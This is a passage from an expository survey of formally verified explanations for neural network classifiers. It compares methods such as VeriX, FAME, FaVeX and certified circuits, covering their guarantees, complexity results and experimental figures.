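| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

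For the convolutional road sign network, the new order made the average explanation 213 pixels smaller on the same images and with the same region. A user who assumed that the prediction needed every pixel in the larger explanation would have been wrong about at least 213 of them on average.

With so many valid explanations, users need a way to choose. VeriX proposes size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy an explanation is, because the orders that gave smaller explanations also gave more sensible-looking ones. A smaller explanation has the advantage that its guarantee lets more pixels vary, but larger ones are equally sound. Whether an explanation looks sensible depends on what people expect the network to use, which may differ from what it actually uses.

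There is better evidence that explanation size indicates whether a prediction is correct. On the fully connected digit network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect predictions 82% of the time on digits and 73% on road signs, where half the examples were incorrect. Explanations are probably larger for incorrect predictions because misclassified images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so few pixels can vary before the label changes.

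### Why separate checks cannot be combined

Testing a batch of pixels is safe because the verifier lets them all vary together. Testing every pixel separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be even faster, but it is unsound because changing two pixels together can change the output even if changing either one alone can't. For example, for the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), changing x1 or x2 alone leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0.

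Boumazouza and colleagues point out that pixels can safely be fixed in parallel. If changing a pixel along with the already free pixels can flip the prediction, freeing more pixels cannot remove that counterexample. A system can therefore look for such pixels simultaneously and add them all to the explanation.

To free many pixels at once, FAME, the system that Boumazouza and colleagues built, uses more than a yes-or-no answer from the verifier. Let c be the predicted class and i a rival. The rival's lead, f_i − f_c, is negative at the original image, and the prediction is safe as long as it stays negative. A standard over-approximation puts a linear upper bound on this lead over the whole region. In a linear function, the effects of the pixels simply add up, so the bound splits into a baseline b_i, which is its value at the original image, and a contribution c_{i,j}, which is the most that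 pixel j can add to it. The batch certificate for a set of pixels A is

Φ(A) = max_{i ≠ c} [ b_i + Σ_{j ∈ A} c_{i,j} ].

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class, however the pixels in A vary within the region.

Suppose there is one rival class, the baseline is −3, and four pixels contribute 1, 1, 2 and 0.5. Each pixel passes when checked alone, since even the largest contribution only raises the bound to −1. Freeing the first, second and fourth pixels together gives −3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the certificate holds. Freeing all four gives +1.5, so the certificate fails, although the bound may be too loose.

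With only one rival class, taking the pixels with the smallest contributions first gives the largest batch. A ten-class problem has nine rivals, and a pixel that adds little to one rival's lead may add a lot to another's. Finding the largest batch becomes a knapsack problem with nine limits, which is NP-hard in general. FAME uses a greedy rule that divides a pixel's contribution to each rival by what remains of that rival's limit, then picks the pixel whose largest ratio is smallest. In a single round, the greedy batch size was within nine pixels of an exact solver's on average, and the greedy rule was about nine to twelve times faster.

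The bound gets looser as more pixels vary, so FAME computes it assuming that at most m pixels change at once, and frees no more than m of them. It then recomputes the bound with those pixels free and up to m others varying, tries different values of m, and repeats until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels in smaller groups or individually. These final tests still follow a traversal order, so Boumazouza and colleagues' claim that FAME eliminates the need for one is true only of the batch rounds.

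### What FAME achieved

The next table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, with ε set to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for road signs. The last column gives the explanation size after an exact verifier removed any pixels that FAME kept unnecessarily.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds | FAME plus exact verifier: pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
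| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were larger on average on the fully connected road sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller.

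FAME's result is minimal only in the sense that its bound can't certify freeing any further pixel. The paper measures the gap to a truly minimal explanation by first running adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that flip the prediction, to identify pixels that must stay, and then running the exact verifier on the rest. It reports an average distance to minimality of 44 pixels for the fully connected digit network and 104 for the convolutional one. These figures appear to count the pixels still in doubt after the attacks, which would make them a worst case. The exact verifier removed far fewer pixels, about nine on the convolutional digit network and fewer than one on average on each of the others.

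The paper also tests FAME on ResNet-2B, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers. With ε at 2/255, one round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the initial bound was so loose. Recomputing the bound repeatedly raised this to 476 pixels and took 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, the paper reports an average of 241 free pixels. The extra steps should only free more pixels, and the paper does not explain the drop. The explanation therefore kept either 548 or 783 pixels, more than half of the image in both cases. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, so nobody knows how many of those pixels are unnecessary.

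### Checking a smaller network first

Simplifying the network also reduces the computation needed for the checks. Bassan and colleagues merge each group of neurons that behave similarly over the region into a single neuron. The smaller network outputs a range for each class instead of a single score, and the range is wide enough to cover any error from the merging. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the pixels are sufficient for the original network too.

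If the ranges overlap, the system searches for an input that flips the prediction in the small network and runs that input through the original network. If the prediction flips there too, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the flip in the small network, so the system splits some of the merged neurons and checks again. Computer scientists call this method abstraction and refinement, and have long used it to verify software and hardware.

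In a toy network with three inputs and two classes, only the third input is fixed. When three hidden neurons are merged into one, the losing class scores between 4 and 28 and the winning class between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting off one of the three neurons narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, and this proves that the third input is sufficient.

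This method reduced the average time per explanation from 208 seconds to 122 on digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on road signs. The difference was larger when runs were stopped early. After 100 seconds, the explanation of a digit had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the same verifier on the full network. Using only a network with 10% of the neurons gave 507 pixels in the same time. Simplifying the network makes the explanation larger but not false, because the ranges account for everything the simplification might have changed.

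### Undecided pixels and the largest networks

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed up the checks by reusing work. Consecutive checks usually differ by one pixel, so their system, FaVeX, starts each proof from the cases used in the previous proof. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the input that has come closest to being one, and varies only the new pixel. Like VeriX+, it begins by testing pixels in batches, but once a single pixel fails, it tests the rest one at a time.

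On a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, FaVeX explained a road sign in 30 seconds on average. Batch testing alone took 477 seconds with the same verifier, and testing the pixels one at a time took 688 seconds. The explanations had 287 pixels in all three cases.

Even with faster checks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without an answer on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues tested a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, the usual procedure took four hours per digit and kept 452 pixels. It found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so there was no evidence that the prediction depended on any of them.

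Their solution sorts the pixels into three groups. A pixel is invariant if the verifier proves that it can vary safely, a counterfactual if the verifier finds a counterexample, and unknown if time runs out. Unknown pixels stay in the explanation, but they may vary during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same network, this reduced the time to 74 minutes per digit. Of the 457 pixels in the average explanation, 207 were counterfactuals and 249 were unknown. For CIFAR-10, the explanations had 733 pixels, including 467 counterfactuals, and took 109 minutes instead of seven hours. These averages come from only three images per dataset.

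De Palma and colleagues consider the counterfactual pixels more important than the unknown ones. But these counterexamples prove less than those from VeriX with a complete verifier, because they also vary the unknown pixels. If all the other pixels in the explanation were fixed, the prediction might still hold with a given counterfactual pixel left free. The explanation is sound, but this procedure does not prove that any particular pixel in it is necessary.

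As of late 2026, the seven-layer network is the largest in this line of work with reported verified explanations. VeriX had already produced sound explanations for a road sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, using a fast over-approximation that took almost two and a half hours per image. The seven-layer network has roughly twice as many units, but the bigger advance is that FaVeX can find counterexamples at this scale. The network was also easier to verify than most networks of its size because its developers had trained it for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

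### The guarantee depends on the region

All these certificates hold only inside the chosen region, which can be very small. The VeriX experiments on road signs use an ε of 0.5%, about one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Calling a pixel irrelevant there means that barely visible changes to it and the other free pixels together cannot change the prediction. The certificate does not cover larger changes, such as a sticker over that part of the sign.

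Small regions also make more pixels look irrelevant. Using the same network and the same image of a 0 throughout, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1%, so the explanation was empty. At 5% some pixels had to stay fixed, and their number grew as ε rose to 100%.

After adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, the average explanation of a correctly classified digit shrank from 177 pixels to 128. The share of correctly classified digits for which no pixel had to be fixed rose from 4% to 52%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the retrained network relies on fewer pixels. The network may instead use just as many pixels but respond less to small changes in each, which complicates comparisons between networks.

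A very large region has a different problem because it contains unrealistic images. At 100%, every free pixel can take any value from black to white independently of its neighbours, so some of these images are random static. The explanation may then include a pixel only because the network misclassifies static, which would never appear in use. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing an ε that keeps the counterexamples realistic, but limiting each pixel separately can't ensure this, since even small independent changes can produce noise that no camera would record.

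The best defence of a small region is that it sometimes covers the changes a user cares about. For the runway images, Wu and colleagues justify an ε of 5% as covering modest changes in brightness, such as those due to weather, and a pilot may well want a guarantee against those. They also suggest showing users how the explanation changes with ε and letting them choose a value for their application. In their example, the resulting map shows the shape of the 0. Choosing ε because it makes the digit clear would be a mistake, though, since that would mean choosing the explanation for its appearance.

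### Which pixels, and how the network uses them

A sufficient set identifies pixels but does not describe how the network combines them. Wu and colleagues give a plausible account of an image of a 2, in which the white pixels at the bottom rule out a 7 and the black pixels on the left and in the middle rule out a 0 and a 3. They support this account with altered images, which they present only as illustrations. With ε at 5%, a black pixel can become no lighter than a very dark grey, so a certificate for perturbations of that size would not cover an image with a new white stroke.

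The label the network gives each counterexample provides some of the missing information. For an image of a 1, Wu and colleagues mark the pixels whose counterexamples the network classified as 8, 5 or 2. But each counterexample can also change many free pixels, so the marked pixel alone may not account for the new label.

Some users care about one particular mistake. If a car misreads a stop sign, reading it as a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than reading it as "no passing", even if the second error takes a smaller change to the image. ViTaX, the system in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the correct class and the named one, then uses binary search to find how many of the top pixels can vary by ε, while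 the others stay fixed, without the named class's score reaching the correct class's. The search only tests how far down the ranking it can go, so it needs about ten checks for 784 pixels instead of hundreds.

ViTaX highlights pixels that can vary while the rest stay fixed, so its result is not a sufficient explanation like VeriX's, in which the highlighted pixels are the fixed ones. The ViTaX certificate also covers only changes to the named class, so the prediction could still change to a third class. Wang and colleagues count the small size of their explanations as an advantage, but a smaller set makes this kind of guarantee weaker because it lets fewer pixels change.

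Other researchers replace the set of features with a more informative statement. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues survey these options using a small network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. At the input (1, 1, 3), the first and third features are a subset-minimal sufficient explanation because x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantee the class, and neither does so alone. An explanation with intervals covers more inputs, for example all those with x1 between 1 and 4 and x3 between 3 and 4. The most general form, which they call a space explanation, can be any logical formula that guarantees the class, such as x1 + x3 ≥ 4 in this case.

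This formula shows that a high value of one feature can make up for a low value of the other, which neither the set nor the intervals can express. It's easy to read only because the network is tiny. The algorithms that produce such formulas typically return several inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of features, and for an image each sum could include hundreds of pixels.

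## The cost of the smallest certified explanation, and networks designed to lower it

The systems for image classifiers find subset-minimal explanations at best. Finding the smallest explanation is so hard for neural networks in general that some researchers have changed the network or the guarantee to avoid the problem.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Problems in the class P have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Three harder classes cover most questions about explanations, and each corresponds to a form of question:

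- NP: "Is there a change to at most k features that flips the output?" Finding one may be hard, but anyone who is shown such a change can run the network and confirm it.
- coNP: "Does this set of features guarantee the prediction for all completions?" A completion is any way of filling in the other features. A "no" is easy to confirm, since one counterexample is enough.
- Σ2P: "Is there a set of at most k features such that, for all completions, the prediction stays the same?" Even if someone proposes a set, checking it is a coNP question.

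*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies the complexity of four questions for models with yes-or-no features. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class #P in the table contains counting problems, which are probably harder still.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
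|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest features that must change to flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
| How many completions give the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding a subset-minimal explanation for a network takes one coNP check per feature. The Σ2P result means that no algorithm can always find the smallest explanation with only polynomially many checks, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that for n features, it is Σ2P-hard even to guarantee an explanation within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest size.

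The smallest explanation is hard to find even for a decision tree, which many people consider easy to read. Barceló and colleagues proposed formally measuring how interpretable a type of model is by the computational complexity of answering questions about it. By this measure, trees and linear classifiers are both more interpretable than networks, but neither is better than the other on every question. They do not claim that this is the right measure, since most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement.

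These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks that simulate arbitrary logical formulas, and finding the smallest explanation may be much easier for networks trained on real data. If a prediction holds with every feature free, a single check shows that the smallest explanation is the empty set. With ten features, there are only 1,024 sets to try. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their framework.

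### When removing one feature at a time works

The usual one-at-a-time procedure relies on monotonicity, which means that fixing an extra feature never breaks a guarantee. Monotonicity holds when the guarantee covers all possible values of the other features. It can fail for a probabilistic sufficient explanation, which only has to preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability when the other features are random. Researchers introduced this weaker requirement because exact explanations can be too large to be useful.

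Suppose a function of three binary features outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The next table shows the probability that the output at (1,1,1) stays the same when the free features are randomized, and the average of this probability over all eight inputs.

| Features fixed | Output preserved at (1,1,1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Any one | 50% | 56.3% |
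| Any two | 50% | 62.5% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

If we require a probability of 60% at (1,1,1), the procedure starts with all three features and stops there, because dropping any one lowers the probability to 50%. But the empty set already meets the requirement.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that, for every model, the average in the last column never falls as more features are fixed. They call a set of fixed features a global explanation if this average meets a threshold. Because the average never falls, removing features one at a time always reaches a subset-minimal global explanation. If a fixed dataset stands in for all possible inputs, this takes polynomial time for any network that runs in polynomial time, but finding a subset-minimal local explanation is still NP-hard for networks. The same difference between global and local explanations holds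 for probabilistic contrastive explanations, where changing the chosen features must flip the output with at least a given probability.

Two further properties determine how close a greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, can get to the smallest global explanation. Both hold when the features are statistically independent. For contrastive explanations, a feature contributes less the more features the set already contains, a property called submodularity. The greedy search then finds a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. For sufficient explanations, the contributions grow as features are added, as in the last column of the table (3.1, 6.3 and 37.5 percentage points). This property is called supermodularity, and its bound is weaker because it also depends on how sharply the contributions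 grow. For local explanations of a network, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bound unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row.

A global explanation doesn't identify what determined a particular applicant's rejection. Using a dataset in place of all inputs can also make an irrelevant feature count as an explanation. If every row has a different account number, fixing the account number identifies the row and so determines the prediction, even if the network ignores account numbers.

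### Additive networks

Linear classifiers are the only models in the first table whose smallest sufficient explanation is easy to find. Each feature has a weight, so we can rank the features by how much each could lower the score and fix the top ones. Neural additive models extend this to curved functions. Each feature x_i goes into its own small network f_i, and the score is

F(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n),

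where β is a constant. The prediction is positive if the score is at least 0.

Consider a model with four features and β = −1. For one input, the contributions are 4, 1, 3 and 3, so the score is 10. The table shows the lowest value each contribution can take when its feature varies within the perturbation region.

| Feature | Contribution at the input | Lowest contribution in the region | Greatest loss |
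|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −6 | 9 |

If the features vary independently, the worst total loss is the sum of the losses of the free features. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the losses of the features outside it add up to at most 10. If we free feature 4 first, we use up 9 of the 10 and can't free anything else, which gives the subset-minimal explanation {1,2,3}. If we free the features with the smallest losses first, we free 1, 2 and 3 for a total loss of 9, which gives the explanation {4}.

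Freeing the features with the smallest losses first always gives a smallest explanation. Suppose a sufficient set includes a feature with a small loss and leaves out one with a larger loss. Swapping the two keeps the set the same size and reduces the total loss of the free features, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating such swaps turns any smallest explanation into one that contains only the features with the largest losses. Ranking features by their current contributions would be wrong here, because feature 1 contributes the most to the score but is the least important to fix.

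Bassan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm with two stages. Finding the exact minimum of each f_i usually takes too much computation, so the first stage uses a verifier to check whether f_i is at least m everywhere in the region, for different values of m. Each check halves the range that could contain the minimum, and the search stops when the ranges for different features no longer overlap, which is enough to rank the features. The second stage uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features must stay fixed. With 24 features, this takes about five checks of the full model.

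They describe the total number of queries as logarithmic, but this assumes enough processors to handle all the features in parallel. On a single processor, the first stage needs at least one query per feature. The first stage also takes longer when two features have nearly equal losses, but they prove that, for ReLU networks, the number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description. Most queries involve a network with only one input, which is much easier to verify than the full model.

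The experiments used medical records and two credit datasets. The comparison methods remove one feature at a time, either in a fixed order or starting with the features the model is least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Smallest: features | Smallest: seconds | Fixed order: features | Fixed order: seconds | Sensitivity order: features | Sensitivity order: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.6 | 635 | 16.3 | 637 |
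| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 | 12.4 | 474 | 3.8 | 408 |
| HELOC | 5.6 | 318 | 15.6 | 146 | 9.5 | 250 |

On the breast cancer data, the subset-minimal explanations were about four times as large as necessary. On CREDIT, ordering by sensitivity gave explanations very close to the smallest size, though it does not guarantee this. The new algorithm was the slowest of the three on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines.

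Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This was faster, taking about 5 seconds on CREDIT and 7 on HELOC, and it produced shorter explanations, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. An explanation smaller than the certified minimum can't be sufficient, so the lower average size was itself a sign of error.

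### When features interact

This efficiency comes with a restriction on what the model can compute. No additive model can output 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features are equal. That would require scores of at least 0 at (0,0) and (1,1) and negative scores at (0,1) and (1,0), but in an additive model the two pairs of scores have the same sum.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that add up the outputs of small networks, each with several inputs. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ2P-hard even when each network has at most a fixed number of inputs. The ranking argument fails because the loss from freeing one feature can depend on which others are free.

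They offer two ways around this. One is a stricter condition called strong sufficiency, which lets each component use its own value for a shared free feature. In their example, the components are f_12(x1, x2) and f_23(x2, x3), the input is (1,0,1), and only x2 is free. With x2 = 0 the components give −2 and 3, and with x2 = 1 they give 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so {1,3} is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because using x2 = 0 in f_12 and x2 = 1 in f_23 gives −4. No real input can have both values, but allowing them makes the losses additive again. An optimiser can then choose the smallest strongly sufficient set, which is always sufficient but may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

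The other way is to limit how far the interactions spread. If one component uses features 1 and 2 and another uses 2 and 3, the algorithm treats all three features as a single group. The groups share no features, so their losses add up exactly and the algorithm finds a true smallest explanation. This is practical only when the groups are small, because the algorithm has to consider every subset of the features in each group.

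With components of up to two features, the strongly sufficient explanations were smaller on average than those from both one-at-a-time baselines on only four of nine tabular datasets, although the method was faster on eight. With small groups, the explanations were smaller on all nine. On HELOC, they included 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the baselines. This probably exaggerates the advantage. The baselines averaged close to 3,600 seconds on some datasets, which suggests that many runs reached a one-hour limit before trying to remove every feature. On a bicycle-rental dataset, raising the number of features per component from two to four increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm no longer finished for every input.

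### Training a network to output its own explanation

Additive models keep the proof but restrict the architecture. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* presents sufficient subset training, a method that works with any architecture but proves nothing about the explanations. The network has a second output that gives each feature a value between 0 and 1, and the features with values of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each example twice, the second time with the features outside the explanation replaced. The training objective rewards a correct prediction, the same prediction on both passes, and a small explanation.

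The replacement values can be constant, random, or chosen by an adversarial attack that looks for the most damaging changes within a region. Bassan and colleagues used attacks for their main image experiments, changing each pixel by up to 0.12. They then tested each explanation by attacking the pixels outside it.

| Dataset | Pixels in the explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
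|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

Producing an explanation takes a fraction of a millisecond, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is far beyond what verifiers can handle. But the attack showed that about 19% of the ImageNet explanations were not sufficient, and the rest have not been proven sufficient.

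Rewarding small explanations also changes the network itself. An explanation of a digit contained about 11 pixels, far fewer than the roughly 180 that VeriX needed on a different network with smaller perturbations. Adversarial training is one likely reason, since it also shrank explanations in the VeriX experiments. When the other pixels were given random values, five pixels were enough to preserve the prediction 99% of the time. Five pixels seem too few to show the shape of a digit. The training could have made a few pixels act as a code for each class, which would be sufficient for this network but tell a person little about the image.

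The explanations were longer for text. For a version of the language model BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they included 29% of the words when a standard mask replaced the others, and 50% when random words did. The predictions stayed the same in 98% and 96% of cases respectively, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

This method can't explain a network that is already in use, because it requires training a new one. The methods it was compared with explained ordinary networks, so the differences in explanation size and reliability partly reflect differences between the networks.

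### Explanations that use prototypes

Another approach keeps the proof but replaces pixels with larger units. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up weighted similarity scores to choose a class. Its usual explanation is a short list of the most similar prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues) shows that such a list can fit images from different classes.

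Their example has five prototypes and two kinds of penguin. The similarities for one image are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, with the 8 for a prototype that resembles a royal penguin's beak. The weighted sums are 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network predicts "royal", and the explanation is that the image contains a royal penguin's beak. If the similarities were 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, the beak would still be the best match, but the network would predict "emperor", with sums of 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal".

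An abductive latent explanation lists enough similarities to guarantee the class. Each item pairs a location in the image with a prototype. If we know how far a location is from one prototype in the network's internal representation, the triangle inequality limits how far it can be from every other prototype. This bounds all the similarity scores, and therefore the weighted sums. The algorithm adds items until they guarantee the predicted class, then removes any that are unnecessary. It does not use a verifier. The guarantee covers every image with the listed similarities, however different its pixels are.

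For photographs of 200 bird species, the explanations averaged 671 pairs when the prediction was correct and included all 98,000 possible pairs when it was incorrect. On CIFAR-10, they averaged only 6.6 pairs for correct predictions and 19.4 for incorrect ones. An alternative method that lists only the highest similarities, regardless of location, needed more than ten prototypes on average for every dataset except handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude from this that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading.

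That conclusion goes too far, because an average above ten does not show that nearly every case is above ten. The bounds also allow combinations of similarities that may not occur for any image, so a list that fails the test might still be sufficient in practice. The large explanations are still a problem for a type of network that its developers present as interpretable by design. The proof also does not show that the "royal beak" prototype responds to beaks, since people supplied that label for the example.

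### Certificates from random samples

Sampling works with any network, but it can't provide certainty. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide an image into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest attribution scores, and blank out the rest. They then restore a few of the blanked patches at random and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, restoring three patches changed a vision transformer's prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef".

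The stability rate is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to test

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For ε = δ = 0.1, that means 150 runs of the network, however large it is. If we only want evidence that at most 10% of additions change the prediction, 22 runs are enough, provided that none of them changes it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, which they define as no addition changing the prediction, but the test can't establish that. It also restores only original patches, so it says nothing about what would happen if those patches showed something else.

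Searching for a short explanation makes sampling less reliable, because each additional set tested is another chance for one to pass by luck. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026), which explains networks that solve optimisation problems, corrects for this by replacing δ with δ/k when it may test k sets. For k = 20 and the same settings as before, each set needs 300 samples, twice as many. The method returns the shortest set that passes along one ranking of the features, and a different ranking might lead to a shorter one. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors, the older sampling method, has no guarantee on size either.

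Random smoothing gives a stronger guarantee, but for an averaged classifier instead of the original. An earlier method, MuS, averages a classifier's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the image. The averaged classifier changes slowly enough to guarantee that adding any few patches won't alter its prediction. But if each copy keeps a quarter of the patches, the guarantee covers at most two added patches, and the averaged classifier is less accurate than the original. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) avoids this substitution by explaining classifiers that already vote over random subsets of features. Its attributions are provably protected against attacks that try to leave the explanation unchanged, but only for such classifiers.

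Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply smoothing to the attribution map. For each of 100 noisy copies of the image, they mark every pixel as inside or outside the top K% of scores. If a pixel gets the same mark often enough to show that that mark's probability exceeds a threshold τ, the smoothed map is guaranteed to give the pixel that mark under any change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

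R limits the change to the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a standard 224 by 224 colour image, each value can move by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one brightness step. But the method works at a scale that exact verifiers can't reach. Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including one with 152 layers, but could certify almost no pixels for Integrated Gradients at the input layer.

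These certificates guarantee that the map is stable, but a stable map can still be wrong about the network. A map that did not depend on the image at all would receive a certificate for every pixel. At the final layer of one classifier, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns. Their certification rates were among the highest in the study, but they were no better than chance at locating the relevant object in a grid of four images.

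## Certified circuits in image classifiers

A circuit is the part of a network's interior that produces some behaviour, such as recognising one kind of road sign, whereas sufficient pixels and attribution scores describe the network's inputs. Finding circuits is a standard task in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a verifier to find circuits in four small image networks and prove that each circuit's output stays close to its network's over a continuous region of inputs.

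### Circuits and patching

To look for a circuit, researchers first divide the network into components, such as single neurons or filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in an image). They then run a candidate circuit while replacing the activations of all the other components, which is called patching. Zero patching sets those activations to 0, and mean patching sets each one to its average over some examples. Other methods use the components' activations on a different input. The circuit counts as faithful if the output stays close enough to the full network's.

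Hadad and colleagues use a tiny network to show how much a circuit's agreement with the full network depends on the inputs. The network computes a − b + c, where a and b both equal max(x, 0) and c equals x, so it always returns x. With zero patching, the circuit {c} also returns x. The circuit {a} returns max(x, 0), which is correct for every x between 0 and 1 but gives 0 instead of −0.5 at x = −0.5. Tests on positive inputs alone can't distinguish the two circuits.

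The usual search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the remaining circuit still passes the test. VeriX uses the same kind of loop for pixels.

### Turning faithfulness into a verification query

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit. The circuit is input-robust if, with the components outside it fixed at constant values α,

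‖f_C(z | outside = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

The region contains every image within ε of at least one of a few chosen examples, and δ is the tolerance.

A verifier normally analyses one network, but this property compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the original network with a copy in which the components outside the circuit are fixed at α. Both receive the same image. The result is an ordinary network with twice as many outputs, and the property requires the difference between two of them to stay within a limit, which an existing verifier can check without modification.

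Patching robustness keeps the image x fixed and varies the patches:

‖f_C(x | outside = h(z)) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where h(z) stands for the activations of the outside components when the full network processes z. In this case the two halves of the stack receive different images. The full network processes z, the circuit processes x, and extra connections copy the outside activations from the first half into the second. Adding a third branch lets the verifier vary the image and the patches in the same query.

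### Results on four networks

The digit network had 34 neurons, and the other three were convolutional networks with 8 to 72 filters. The runway network came from the VeriX experiments. Each circuit had to explain a batch of three test images, which came from the same class in the classification tasks. Each dataset had 100 batches, except road signs, which had 129. Hadad and colleagues ran the search twice on each batch, once testing the circuit only on sampled images and once using the verifier at every step. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found by sampling also stayed within tolerance over the whole region.

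| Dataset | Components in the network | Sampling: components kept | Sampling: seconds | Sampling: within tolerance over the region | Certified: components kept | Certified: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 0.31 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 |
| Road signs | 48 | 28.9 | 0.11 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 |
| Runway | 8 | 5.8 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 |

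All the certified circuits stayed within tolerance, because the search removed a component only after proving that the circuit would stay within tolerance without it. The percentages for sampling exclude the batches on which the verifier timed out, which were at most 5% of the batches for each dataset.

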